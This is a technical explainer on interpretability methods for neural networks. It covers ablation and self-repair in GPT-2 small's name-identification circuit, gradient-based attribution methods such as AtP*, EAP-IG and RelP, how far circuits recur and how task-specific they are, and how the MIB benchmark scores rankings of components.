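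Three distortions at six strengths each, counting zero as a strength, give 6³ = 216 combinations. One has no distortion, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. TestifAI runs the 91 combinations with at most two distortions, measures how often the model is right in each, and trains a random forest to predict the model's accuracy on the other 125. With four distortions there are 1,296 combinations, of which only 171 have two or fewer.

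If the distortions acted independently, multiplying their separate effects would give their combined effect, and no forest would be needed. A model that keeps 90%, 80% and 70% of its accuracy under three separate distortions would keep 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, under all three together. The tests of pairs show where the actual accuracy differs from this product, and the forest learns those differences.

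Arif and colleagues tried this on four image tasks, including traffic signs and driving scenes, and one language task. The estimated accuracy for a group of combinations was typically within 7 percentage points of the true value. The largest error, 10.9 points, was for the group with all three distortions at strength 3 or more. Skipping the three-way tests saved 58% of the runs, and stopping each test once its result had settled raised the saving to as much as 83%. However, the researchers used some real three-way results to choose the forest's settings, so it didn't learn entirely from tests of one and two distortions.

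They also measured how realistic the distorted inputs were, and found that they could predict this too from inputs with one or two distortions. A user can then exclude combinations that are too unrealistic to matter. But the measure isn't reliable for individual images, since some pictures were recognisable and others with the same score weren't.

TestifAI assumes that the effects of three distortions together also show up when the distortions are tested in pairs. If a model fails only when blur, glare and low contrast occur together, pairwise tests will miss the failure. The random forest's predictions are bounded, which helps inside a climate model but here makes them too optimistic whenever three distortions do more damage than the worst pair. Arif and colleagues suggest running a modest number of three-way tests when someone suspects such effects. Adding these tests reduced the errors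 in their experiments.

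## Removing attention heads from GPT-2 small

Hiding words in a prompt shows which words a model relies on. To find which of the model's components use those words, researchers ablate the components. The most studied example is a small grammar task in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The model has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in all, so removing each head separately takes 145 runs, including one with nothing removed. A computer can also test all 10,296 pairs of heads, but not all of the roughly 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets.

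The model reads a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers call the task *indirect object identification*, because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. The answer is a single token, and a program can generate thousands of similar sentences by changing the names, places and objects. The usual measurement is the margin between the two names:

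margin = score for "Mary" − score for "John"

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues measured an average margin of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A margin of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The correct name had the higher score in 99.3% of the sentences. GPT-2 small got only 79.7% right in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), probably because that test required the correct name to score higher than every other token.

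### How the heads find the name

Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together identify the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. A head *attends to* a token when it gives that token a large share in its mixture. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and add information about its position to the residual stream. At the last token, a second group of heads passes this information on, which makes a third group attend less to "John" and more to "Mary". The heads in the third group copy the name they attend to into the output, so Wang and colleagues call them *name movers*.

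Wang and colleagues found the name movers by path patching, a variant of activation patching. They ran the model on a sentence and replaced one head's output with its value on a version with three unrelated names. Every other head kept its original output, so the change could reach the final scores only directly or through MLP blocks. The patch lowered the margin a lot for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from 0. It raised the margin for heads 10.7 and 11.10. These *negative name movers* lower the score of the name they attend to. The team speculates that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

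Further tests supported these roles. When the researchers put a name through a name mover's weights alone, the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also expected that if the model discards the repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, which should do no harm, the figure was 0.4%. As with the shortened trolley puzzle, the strangeness of the input therefore can't explain the result.

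### What to put in place of a removed head

Each value used to replace a head's output removes something different. Suppose a head outputs 11 when the answer is Mary and 9 when it is John, the two answers are equally common, and the next part of the model subtracts 10. The result should then be +1 for Mary and −1 for John.

| Replacement | Value written | Result after subtracting 10 | Average squared error |
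|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 | 101 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Resampled (value from a random other input) | 9 or 11 | −1 or +1 | 2 |
| Optimal (the constant with the lowest error) | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Zero ablation removes the information about the name, but it also removes the constant 10 that the next part relies on, and losing that constant causes nearly all the error. Mean ablation removes only what varies between inputs. Resampling keeps the head's output realistic, but half the time it supplies the wrong name. The optimal constant equals the mean here because the rest of the calculation is linear and the error is squared, but in a real model the two can differ.

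Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy, so they replaced each head's output with an average instead. An average preserves whatever the sentences used to compute it have in common. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so averaging over those sentences would preserve the information that some name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task. They therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They also averaged within each sentence template, so that each position kept the same grammatical role.

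Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement value can do damage. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the component carried. *Spoofing* is the insertion of false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or produces a combination of activations that never occurred in training. They want to measure deletion only, so they look for the constant

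a* = the value of a that minimizes the average loss between the model with the component fixed at a and the intact model

The replacement constant starts at the mean, and gradient descent improves it. No other constant can have a lower average loss. A random replacement that doesn't depend on the input can't do better either, since its loss is an average of the losses of constants.

They then compared the methods on the name task for every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resampling. By this measure, spoofing caused about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and almost nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation.

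The ranking of components also depends on the ablation method. For their reference ranking, Li and Janson replaced each component's value with the one it takes on the same sentence with different random names, which leaves most of the sentence intact. The ranking from optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.907 with this reference, compared with about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling and 0.590 for zero ablation.

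One weakness of optimal ablation is that the constant depends on the mix of test prompts. If "Mary" were the answer in 90% of them, a constant that always favoured "Mary" would do little harm, so a head essential for telling the names apart would look unimportant.

### Evidence from other models

Fixing a unit at its mean sometimes does significantly more damage than fixing it at zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* when they removed more and more units from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. A likely reason is that these networks turn every negative number into zero, so their units are often at zero but may rarely be at their mean. The outputs of attention heads are not concentrated at zero in this way.

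In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared zero and mean ablation in seven language models. For each of 67 grammatical rules, they found the 1% of units (individual numbers in the residual stream) that responded most differently to correct and incorrect sentences. They then ablated these units and measured how much worse the model became at preferring the correct sentence.

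In five of the models, the drops in accuracy from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The average activations in these models are only about 0.00001 to 0.0001 in size, so both methods write almost the same value, and the high correlations don't show that the choice of method is harmless. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and only 0.541 for GPT2-XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small whose average activations are often well away from zero.

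The choice of ablation method also affected the comparison with random units. Averaged over the seven models, zero ablation of the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.61%, compared with 1.68% for random units. With mean ablation, the figures were 7.88% and 5.82%. The effect of ablating the selected units barely changed, but the gap between selected and random units shrank from about 6 points to 2. Mean ablation alone would therefore give much weaker evidence that the selected units are special.

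### Other heads make up the loss

After identifying the three name movers, Wang and colleagues removed all three at once to check that they hadn't missed any. The margin fell by only 5%. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads now had a strong direct effect on the answer. They called the eight strongest *backup name movers*. In the intact model, four of the eight already behave much like name movers, and the others attend to different names or to both.

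This is self-repair, and it makes a single ablation a poor measure of a head's importance. Path patching had found the name movers because it doesn't let the other heads respond. Wang and colleagues suspect that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them, but they didn't test this.

The researchers tested how complete their list of heads was. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with means, the circuit still produced 87% of the full model's margin. But a circuit can pass this test while omitting components that matter only when others are removed, so they also removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the margins. The two margins stayed close when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class, such as the name movers. When they searched for the worst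 sets, they found some for which the margins differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. The circuit therefore leaves out some important heads or interactions between heads.

The MLP blocks follow a similar pattern. The model still did the task well without any one block other than the first, but it could not do the task without all the blocks after the first.

Other researchers soon found self-repair outside this task. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) summarizes this work. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that later layers in the language model Chinchilla 7B compensated for removed ones, which they called the *Hydra effect*. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the score of whatever token the model is predicting. When an ablation weakens that prediction, the head suppresses it less.

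In 2024, Rushing and Nanda traced self-repair to at least two causes. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so removing one contribution makes the others count for more. Also, a few neurons in late layers normally counteract an earlier head and do so less once that head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

### How much the backups contribute

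*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in GPT-2 small with zero ablation. The test sentences all followed one template. The intact model's margin was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Separate effects added up | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Within each group the effects are nearly additive, so the excess comes from interactions between the groups. Either group is largely enough on its own, much like either input of min(1, x1 + x2). Removing a random set of 11 heads produced no such excess.

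Gong and colleagues also computed how much each group of heads adds directly to the margin.

| Heads | Intact model | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

The eight heads known as backups roughly tripled their contribution to the margin, an increase of 1.11. The combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.17, going from negative to positive. About half of the repair therefore happened outside the backups, which helps explain why a margin of 1.27 remained after all 11 heads were removed. Some of the change in the other 133 heads probably comes from the negative name movers, whose effect weakens when there is less of a prediction to suppress.

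To test whether the backups cause part of the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Rescaling of the stream can't explain most of the backups' response, because they kept about 80% of the growth in their ablation effects when the scale was fixed at its original value.

### Conditional co-ablation

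Single ablations and gradients both give zero for a backup head that does nothing in the intact model, as they do for an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect twice, with and without the name movers, and rank the heads by how much their effect grows when the name movers are removed. They call this *conditional co-ablation*.

Let S be the set of heads already known to matter, here the three name movers, and let u be one of the remaining heads. Write z for the model's scores for all possible next tokens, with a subscript for the heads removed (z₀ means none). The effects of removing u from the intact model and from the damaged one are

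δ_u = z₀ − z_u

δ_u|S = z_S − z_(S and u)

and the score of head u is

comp_u(S) = E(δ_u|S) − E(δ_u)

E measures the size of a change in the scores. If v_i is the change for token i and p_i is the probability that the intact model gives it, then

E(v) = average over prompts of Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ p_i v_i

Subtracting v̄ is necessary because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Weighting by p_i makes changes to likely tokens count for more.

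The difference δ_u|S − δ_u is the sum of all the interactions between u and the removed heads. With three name movers, there are seven interactions: three with one name mover, three with two, and one with all three. The method measures only their sum, so interactions of opposite sign can cancel. But it needs only two runs per candidate, plus one with only S removed. For 141 candidates, that is 283 runs per prompt, not counting the run of the intact model. On a single graphics processor, the test took under six seconds for GPT-2 small with 48 prompts, and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads.

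Gong and colleagues checked whether the ranking puts the eight known backup heads above the other 133. They measured this by the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score used for the ranking | State of the model | Chance of ranking the backup higher |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head | intact | 0.603 |
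| Best gradient estimate of that effect | intact | 0.665 |
| Correlation of the head's activity with the name movers' | intact | 0.93 |
| Effect of ablating the head | name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Best gradient estimate of that effect | name movers removed | 0.779 |
| Change in the gradient estimate | both | 0.938 |
| Conditional co-ablation | both | 0.941 |

Gong and colleagues emphasize the comparison of 0.941 with 0.665, the best result of any gradient or ablation score on the intact model. This supports their claim that comparing the two states is what matters, and the gradient estimates improve just as much when used to compare them. But looking for heads that are active when the name movers are active gives 0.93 without removing anything, so the backups can also be found in the intact model by examining pairs of heads.

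Even with an overall ranking score of 0.941, only four of the top eight heads were known backups. The replacement value also affected the scores. Mean ablation raised this one from 0.941 to 0.974 and the score for ordinary single ablation from 0.603 to 0.753.

The result depended heavily on the choice of S. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most similar to the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and size of the change to the output. With the 16 best-matching sets in place of the name movers, the ranking of the backups fell to about 0.40. This strong matched random control shows that the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads and not to damage in general.

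This test may be circular, since Wang and colleagues found the backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list using only the intact model. It contained five heads that attend to the correct name and copy it but contribute little to the answer. Conditional co-ablation ranked these heads at 0.983, and single ablation ranked them at 0.444.

Outside this task, the evidence is weaker. Across 12 tests in GPT-2 small with other prompts and other sets of removed heads, the rank correlation between the score and the repair each head actually performed averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the top-ranked heads along with the main ones did about 2 to 22 times as much damage as removing random heads. Someone also has to supply the main heads, because the method can't find them.

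### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that other parts of the model always respond to a component's signal in a fixed proportion. Removing the component removes the signal, and the response changes accordingly. They deny that any component switches on when another is lost.

To test this, they vary the signal gradually. Take two prompts with opposite answers, such as one sentence with the names exchanged. A component has the activation a on the first prompt and a′ on the second. Let m be the midpoint between them and Δ = a′ − a. Any replacement value v then corresponds to a *dose*

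λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

At a dose of +1, the component keeps its normal value. At −1, it takes the value from the opposite prompt. At 0, it takes the midpoint of the two values, which carries no information about which answer is right.

Suppose the activation is 6 on one prompt and 2 on the other, so the mean m is 4 and the difference Δ is −4. Zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × 4 / (−4) = −2, which is twice the signal for the wrong answer. If the activations are 4.1 and 3.9, the dose is −40. Zero ablation can therefore do far more than remove a signal, and its strength varies from prompt to prompt.

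Mean ablation is better, but it has the same problem. For the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, its median dose was almost exactly 0. The dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 in 40% of the prompt pairs for 9.6 and in 8% for 9.9.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measure what another part r contributes. They replace its activation with the one from the opposite prompt, in a model where the main component has the corresponding dose, and record how far the margin falls. They find that the contribution follows a straight line:

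E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

The intercept own_r is what r contributes when the main signal is neutral, and the slope γ_r is how strongly r responds to that signal. They call r a *counterweight* if the slope is negative and a *relay* if it is positive.

For example, a counterweight with own = 0.1 and γ = −0.3 contributes 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 in the intact model, slightly lowering the margin. Neutralizing the main signal raises its contribution to 0.1, and reversing the signal raises it to 0.4. Someone who ran only the ablation would see the head switch from hindering the answer to helping it and might call it a backup, even though its slope stayed at −0.3.

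### Where the straight line holds

Most of the evidence comes from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judging whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the contribution of these neurons and measured 81 later directions, most of them single neurons. They had selected these directions because their weights raise or lower the scores of words such as "true" and "false". Of the 81, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

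They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested them at +½ and −½. The typical prediction was off by 9% of the range over which the direction's contribution varied. They could also partly predict the size of the slopes from the weights alone, using how well a direction's input weights line up with the main neuron's output (rank correlation 0.73). This supports the idea that the connection exists before any ablation.

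They repeated the test on the name task, varying the dose of heads 9.6 and 9.9. Ten other heads from the published circuit lie in later layers, so the change can affect them. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, the negative name mover that McDougall and colleagues had studied, had a slope of −0.89, seven times the next largest. Two backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes too small to distinguish from zero.

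The tenth head, 11.10, had a curved response. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that it was responding to the main heads through 10.7. When they varied the dose of 10.7 together with the two name movers, the curve became almost straight. The explanation is sensible, but they found it after seeing the exception.

The law holds only between −1 and +1, and beyond −1 the response levels off. The half doses used to test it lie between the fitted points, so other smooth, nearly straight curves would also do well on the test. The results for GPT-2 small depend somewhat on the measurement at the normal dose. Without it, two of the seven heads no longer pass, and one head in an earlier layer, which the change can't reach, passes. Both tasks have single-token answers, so it's unclear whether the law applies to longer texts.

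### What would decide between the two accounts

Both accounts predict that a backup's contribution grows when the name movers are removed. Conditional co-ablation compares only the intact model with the damaged one, and a straight line fits any two points. Intermediate doses are more informative because, if the backups worked like a switch, they should stay at their resting level until the main signal had fallen far enough, and only then rise.

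Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter and measured how much the margin fell when they also ablated a backup head.

| Reduction in the name movers' output | Extra loss from ablating a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The steps are almost equal and begin with the first quarter, which fits the dose account well. But these figures are averages over the backup heads, and several heads that switch on at different points could also produce a nearly straight average. The separate lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted for each head make that explanation less likely.

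The two accounts are more similar than they sound. Gong and colleagues prove that backups can be invisible in an intact model by using a hypothetical backup that contributes 1 − q, where q is the strength of the main signal. This backup is dormant at the normal level, q = 1, because it contributes nothing there, but its contribution grows linearly as q falls. A linear response below the normal level therefore doesn't rule out dormancy.

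Not all counterweights oppose the main heads in the intact model. Head 10.7 lowers the margin, but the eight backups together add 0.57 to it. For the backups, a negative slope means only that they would add less if the main signal were stronger.

Head 10.6 fits the dose account less well. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup because its direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. But Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for two backups, including 10.6. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Gong and colleagues removed three heads by setting them to zero, which may be a large negative dose, while Ahmad and colleagues varied only two heads and measured total effects instead of direct ones.

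The best test would be to strengthen the name movers' signal beyond its normal level, since Ahmad and colleagues only tried doses from +1 down to −7. If the backups respond in proportion, their contribution should keep falling along the same line at +1.25 and +1.5. If they are switches that are off in the intact model, their contribution should stay flat. The steps would have to be small, because a response that levels off for other reasons would look like a switch. The experiment should also use all three name movers and measure each of the eight backups separately, including 10.6.

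If the line continues through the normal level, researchers could find backups by changing the main heads slightly in an intact model, and gradients might be enough to detect them. If the line goes flat at that level, researchers will have to remove the main heads first, and any list of components drawn up from the intact model will miss some backups.

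## Ranking hundreds of thousands of neurons with gradients

Testing GPT-2 small's attention heads one at a time takes few runs, but a language model with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, can have 350,208 neurons. Patching each neuron on 1,000 prompts for a single task takes about 350 million runs, or four days at a thousand runs per second. If each prompt has 100 tokens, patching each neuron separately at every token would take more than a year.

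Researchers therefore use gradients to estimate each patch's effect, and run real patches only on the components that look important. Several methods produce these estimates, and their results disagree more than one would hope.

### Attribution patching

Suppose a patch replaces an activation a with its value a′ from a second prompt. If L is the measurement of interest, such as the margin between two names, the effect of the patch is

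effect = L(a′) − L(a)

A Taylor expansion around a gives

L(a′) = L(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a + terms in (a′ − a)² and higher

and dropping the higher terms leaves

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

This estimate is called *attribution patching*. One forward pass on each of the two prompts records a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives every slope, so three passes are enough to estimate the effect of every component. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed the method in 2022, though engineers had already used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network to prune. It's the same first-order estimate as in the weather forecasts, applied to activations inside the model instead of its inputs.

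Suppose a head divides its attention between "Mary" and "John". If x is the lead of Mary's score over John's, Mary's share of the attention is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose also that the margin is 4p, so its slope with respect to x is 4p(1 − p).

| x on the first prompt | x after the patch | Real change in margin | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.192 | −0.188 |
| 6 | −2 | −3.51 | −0.08 |

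The estimate is good for the small change but useless for the large one. At x = 6, Mary already gets 99.8% of the attention, so the slope is almost zero, which is called saturation. The patch moves the head far outside this flat region, and the gradient at x = 6 contains no information about what happens there.

### The two repairs in AtP*

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) found that saturation hides important components in real models. An attention head computes its attention scores by comparing a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each token it can attend to. In Pythia-12B, an open language model, attribution patching ranked many queries and keys low even though patching them had a large effect.

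They fix this by recomputing the attention shares exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, Mary's share actually changes by −0.878 and the slope of the margin with respect to that share is 4, so their product gives the correct change of −3.51. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

The other failure comes from cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later components, and the two effects can have opposite signs, as they do in self-repair. Suppose the direct effect is +2.0 and the indirect effect is −1.8, so the total is 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the real value.

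To reduce such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues use a method they call *GradDrop*. They repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, then add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect runs through only one of them. Blocking that layer gives 2.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.02. The score is then 2.2 / 11 = 0.2. It matches the real effect exactly only by coincidence, but the component is no longer near the bottom of the ranking.

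AtP* is attribution patching with both repairs. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the runs each method needed to find the most important components and confirm them with real patches. Plain attribution patching needed fewer runs than the alternatives, which included patching random groups of components, and AtP* needed fewer still. Both methods did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated passages than on carefully matched prompts.

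GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because the cancellation usually depends on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend plain attribution patching for neurons on a large set of prompts. They are less sure that gradients work for whole layers, where the changes are larger and the response is less linear.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Another remedy for saturation is Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line. *Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients*, or EAP-IG, draws the line between the two prompts' token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the model's input. It computes the gradient at m points on that line:

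score = (a′ − a) · (average of ∂L/∂a over the m points)

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used five points, the number the method's developers recommend. If x moves evenly between −2 and 6 in the example, the five points are −2, −0.4, 1.2, 2.8 and 4.4. The average slope at these points is 0.47, so the estimate is −3.77, which is 7% too large but far better than −0.08.

All the components change together along this line, so EAP-IG doesn't strictly estimate the effect of patching one of them. Suppose y = min(1, x1 + x2), with both inputs at 1 and patched values of 0. Patching either input alone has no effect. But along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope for each input is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so with enough points each input gets a score of magnitude 1/2, the same as its Shapley value. This could help find the backup heads that ordinary gradients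 miss, but a component with a high EAP-IG score may have no effect when patched alone.

### Relevance patching

*Relevance patching*, or RelP (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), keeps the three passes of attribution patching but changes the rules of the backward pass. The new rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing an image classifier's output back to pixels. They hold constant some quantities that an ordinary gradient would let vary.

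GPT-2's neurons use a smooth function called GELU, which multiplies its input u by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on u. At u = −0.75, the factor is about 0.227 and the output is −0.17. The curve is at its lowest point there, so its slope is zero. The ordinary gradient estimate of the effect of setting u to 0 is therefore zero, although the output actually rises by 0.17. RelP holds the factor constant, which gives the correct estimate of 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17. This method is exact here because u is set to 0, and it would be only approximate for other values. RelP also holds constant the factor that rescales the residual stream before each block.

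Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences from the name task. Each cell below shows the correlation for attribution patching, then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
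| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

The improvement is impressive, especially for MLP blocks, where attribution patching in GPT-2 large was no better than noise. But in Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight models tested, even RelP left most of the variation unexplained. The correlations are also for the outputs of whole blocks, so they don't show how well either method ranks single neurons.

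| Method | Forward passes per prompt pair | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | one per component, plus 2 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| AtP* | fewer than 4 | one per layer, plus 1 |
| EAP-IG with 5 points | 6 or 7 | 5 |
| RelP | 2 | 1 |

### Do the rankings describe a task?

If the top-ranked components form a circuit that explains how a model does a task, mostly the same components should rank highly in every example of the task, and they should matter more for that task than for others. Li and Subramani tested both predictions with EAP-IG and RelP on five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

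The six tasks were the name task, adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions, answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and answering two sets of school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). The researchers paired every prompt with an altered version that had a different answer.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every component and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components that made the top 10% in at least half of the examples. The researchers then set the whole circuit to zero and measured the model's accuracy on 200 other examples. They did all this twice, once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with single neurons (229,376 to 350,208). They calculated three quantities:

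reuse = average share of an example's top 10% that belongs to the task's circuit

necessity = (accuracy without a random control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit

The random control set came from outside the circuit and was supposed to match its size and its mix of heads and blocks.

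| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks recur from example to example, but they aren't specific to a task. When EAP-IG was used to find the circuits, removing another task's circuit did almost exactly as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits are task-specific, but they include only a tiny part of the neurons that the ranking selects in any one example.

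Reuse of 3.9% is still well above chance. With random scores, each neuron would make the top 10% in about 100 of the 1,000 examples and practically none would reach 500, so reuse would be practically zero. The few neurons that recur are also important. In Gemma 2 2B, the average circuit had 2,242 neurons, less than 1% of the total.

The name task is the exception, since removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. A further test on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. It used features from *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Removing the features that recurred across sentences had no effect, but removing the top 10% of each sentence's own features severely lowered the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features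 that select the name differ between sentences. Low reuse can therefore occur because different examples need different units, not only because the ranking is noisy.

On the other tasks, features had much the same trade-off as neurons. Reuse in Gemma 2 2B averaged 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and the specificity gaps were nearly equal. The main conclusions also held when the researchers replaced activations with their means instead of with zeros.

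### Most of the overlap is MLP blocks

EAP-IG lacked specificity because it selected mostly MLP blocks for every task. The top 10% of Gemma 2 2B's components is 24 components, and 20 to 24 of these were MLP blocks, depending on the task. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two sets of 24 must share at least 22. A model that loses nearly all its MLP blocks will fail at everything, so the test could hardly have shown specificity in this model.

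The MLP blocks also undermine the control for heads and blocks. In all five models, a typical EAP-IG circuit contained more than half of the model's MLP blocks, so a control set drawn from outside the circuit couldn't contain as many. The necessity of 0.56 may therefore partly reflect that ablating MLP blocks does more damage than ablating attention heads. The control for neurons doesn't have this problem because neurons are plentiful and all of one type.

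For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani also removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not the other's, using a stricter definition that required a component to appear in every example. Removing addition's components this way eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, accuracy fell about as much on the rest as on the task itself, or more. So the shared MLP blocks don't fully explain the results, and addition seems to depend on some components of its own.

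### The proxy matters more than the task

EAP-IG and RelP are both meant to find the important components, yet the rank correlation between their scores for heads and blocks on the same example averaged only 0.36. Li and Subramani also measured the overlap between circuits as the number of components in both, divided by the number in either. EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks for the same task overlapped by 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

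The list of important components in this study therefore depended more on the proxy than on the task, which is a serious problem for anyone who reads it as a description of how the model does addition. Some of the 0.56 comes from the MLP blocks, but the overlap between the two methods was still only 0.23. For neurons it was even lower, at 0.16.

The two scores measure different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Li and Subramani computed RelP's gradient on the altered prompt, so the score estimates how much a component would help to restore the answer. EAP-IG instead averages over points between the two prompts. As in the toy function, the starting point can change which components look important without either result being wrong.

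Their version of RelP also held each head's attention shares constant, which Jafari and colleagues had not done. This matters for the name task because some heads in GPT-2 small work by changing where the name movers attend, and a backward pass with fixed attention leaves out that effect.

It's unclear which ranking is more accurate, because Li and Subramani ablated whole circuits rather than single components. The earlier correlations for Gemma 2 2B favour RelP, but they cover only one task and the version with free attention.

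### How the MIB benchmark scores a ranking

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*, or MIB, appeared in 2025 and provides a common test for such rankings. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, describe how it works. It has 12 combinations of a model and a task, including the name task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. For a given ranking, the benchmark keeps the top k components and replaces all the others with their values from an altered prompt. It then computes

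faithfulness(k) = [margin(k) − margin(0)] / [margin(all) − margin(0)]

where margin(k) is the lead of the correct answer with k components kept. Faithfulness is 0 when every component has its patched value and 1 when none does. The benchmark measures it at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the components and takes the area under the curve as the main score, called CPR.

Arora and colleagues point out two flaws in CPR. First, it measures area on a linear scale of circuit size, so half the width covers circuits with 50% to 100% of the components, and the smallest circuits barely affect the score. A random ranking gets about 0.25 because faithfulness rises from about 0 to 1 over that range. Second, faithfulness has no upper limit, so a circuit that leaves out components that oppose the answer, such as the negative name movers, can have a larger margin than the full model. A ranking that reproduced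 the full model's margin at every size would score about 1, so a score far above 1 means the circuits exaggerate the model's behaviour.

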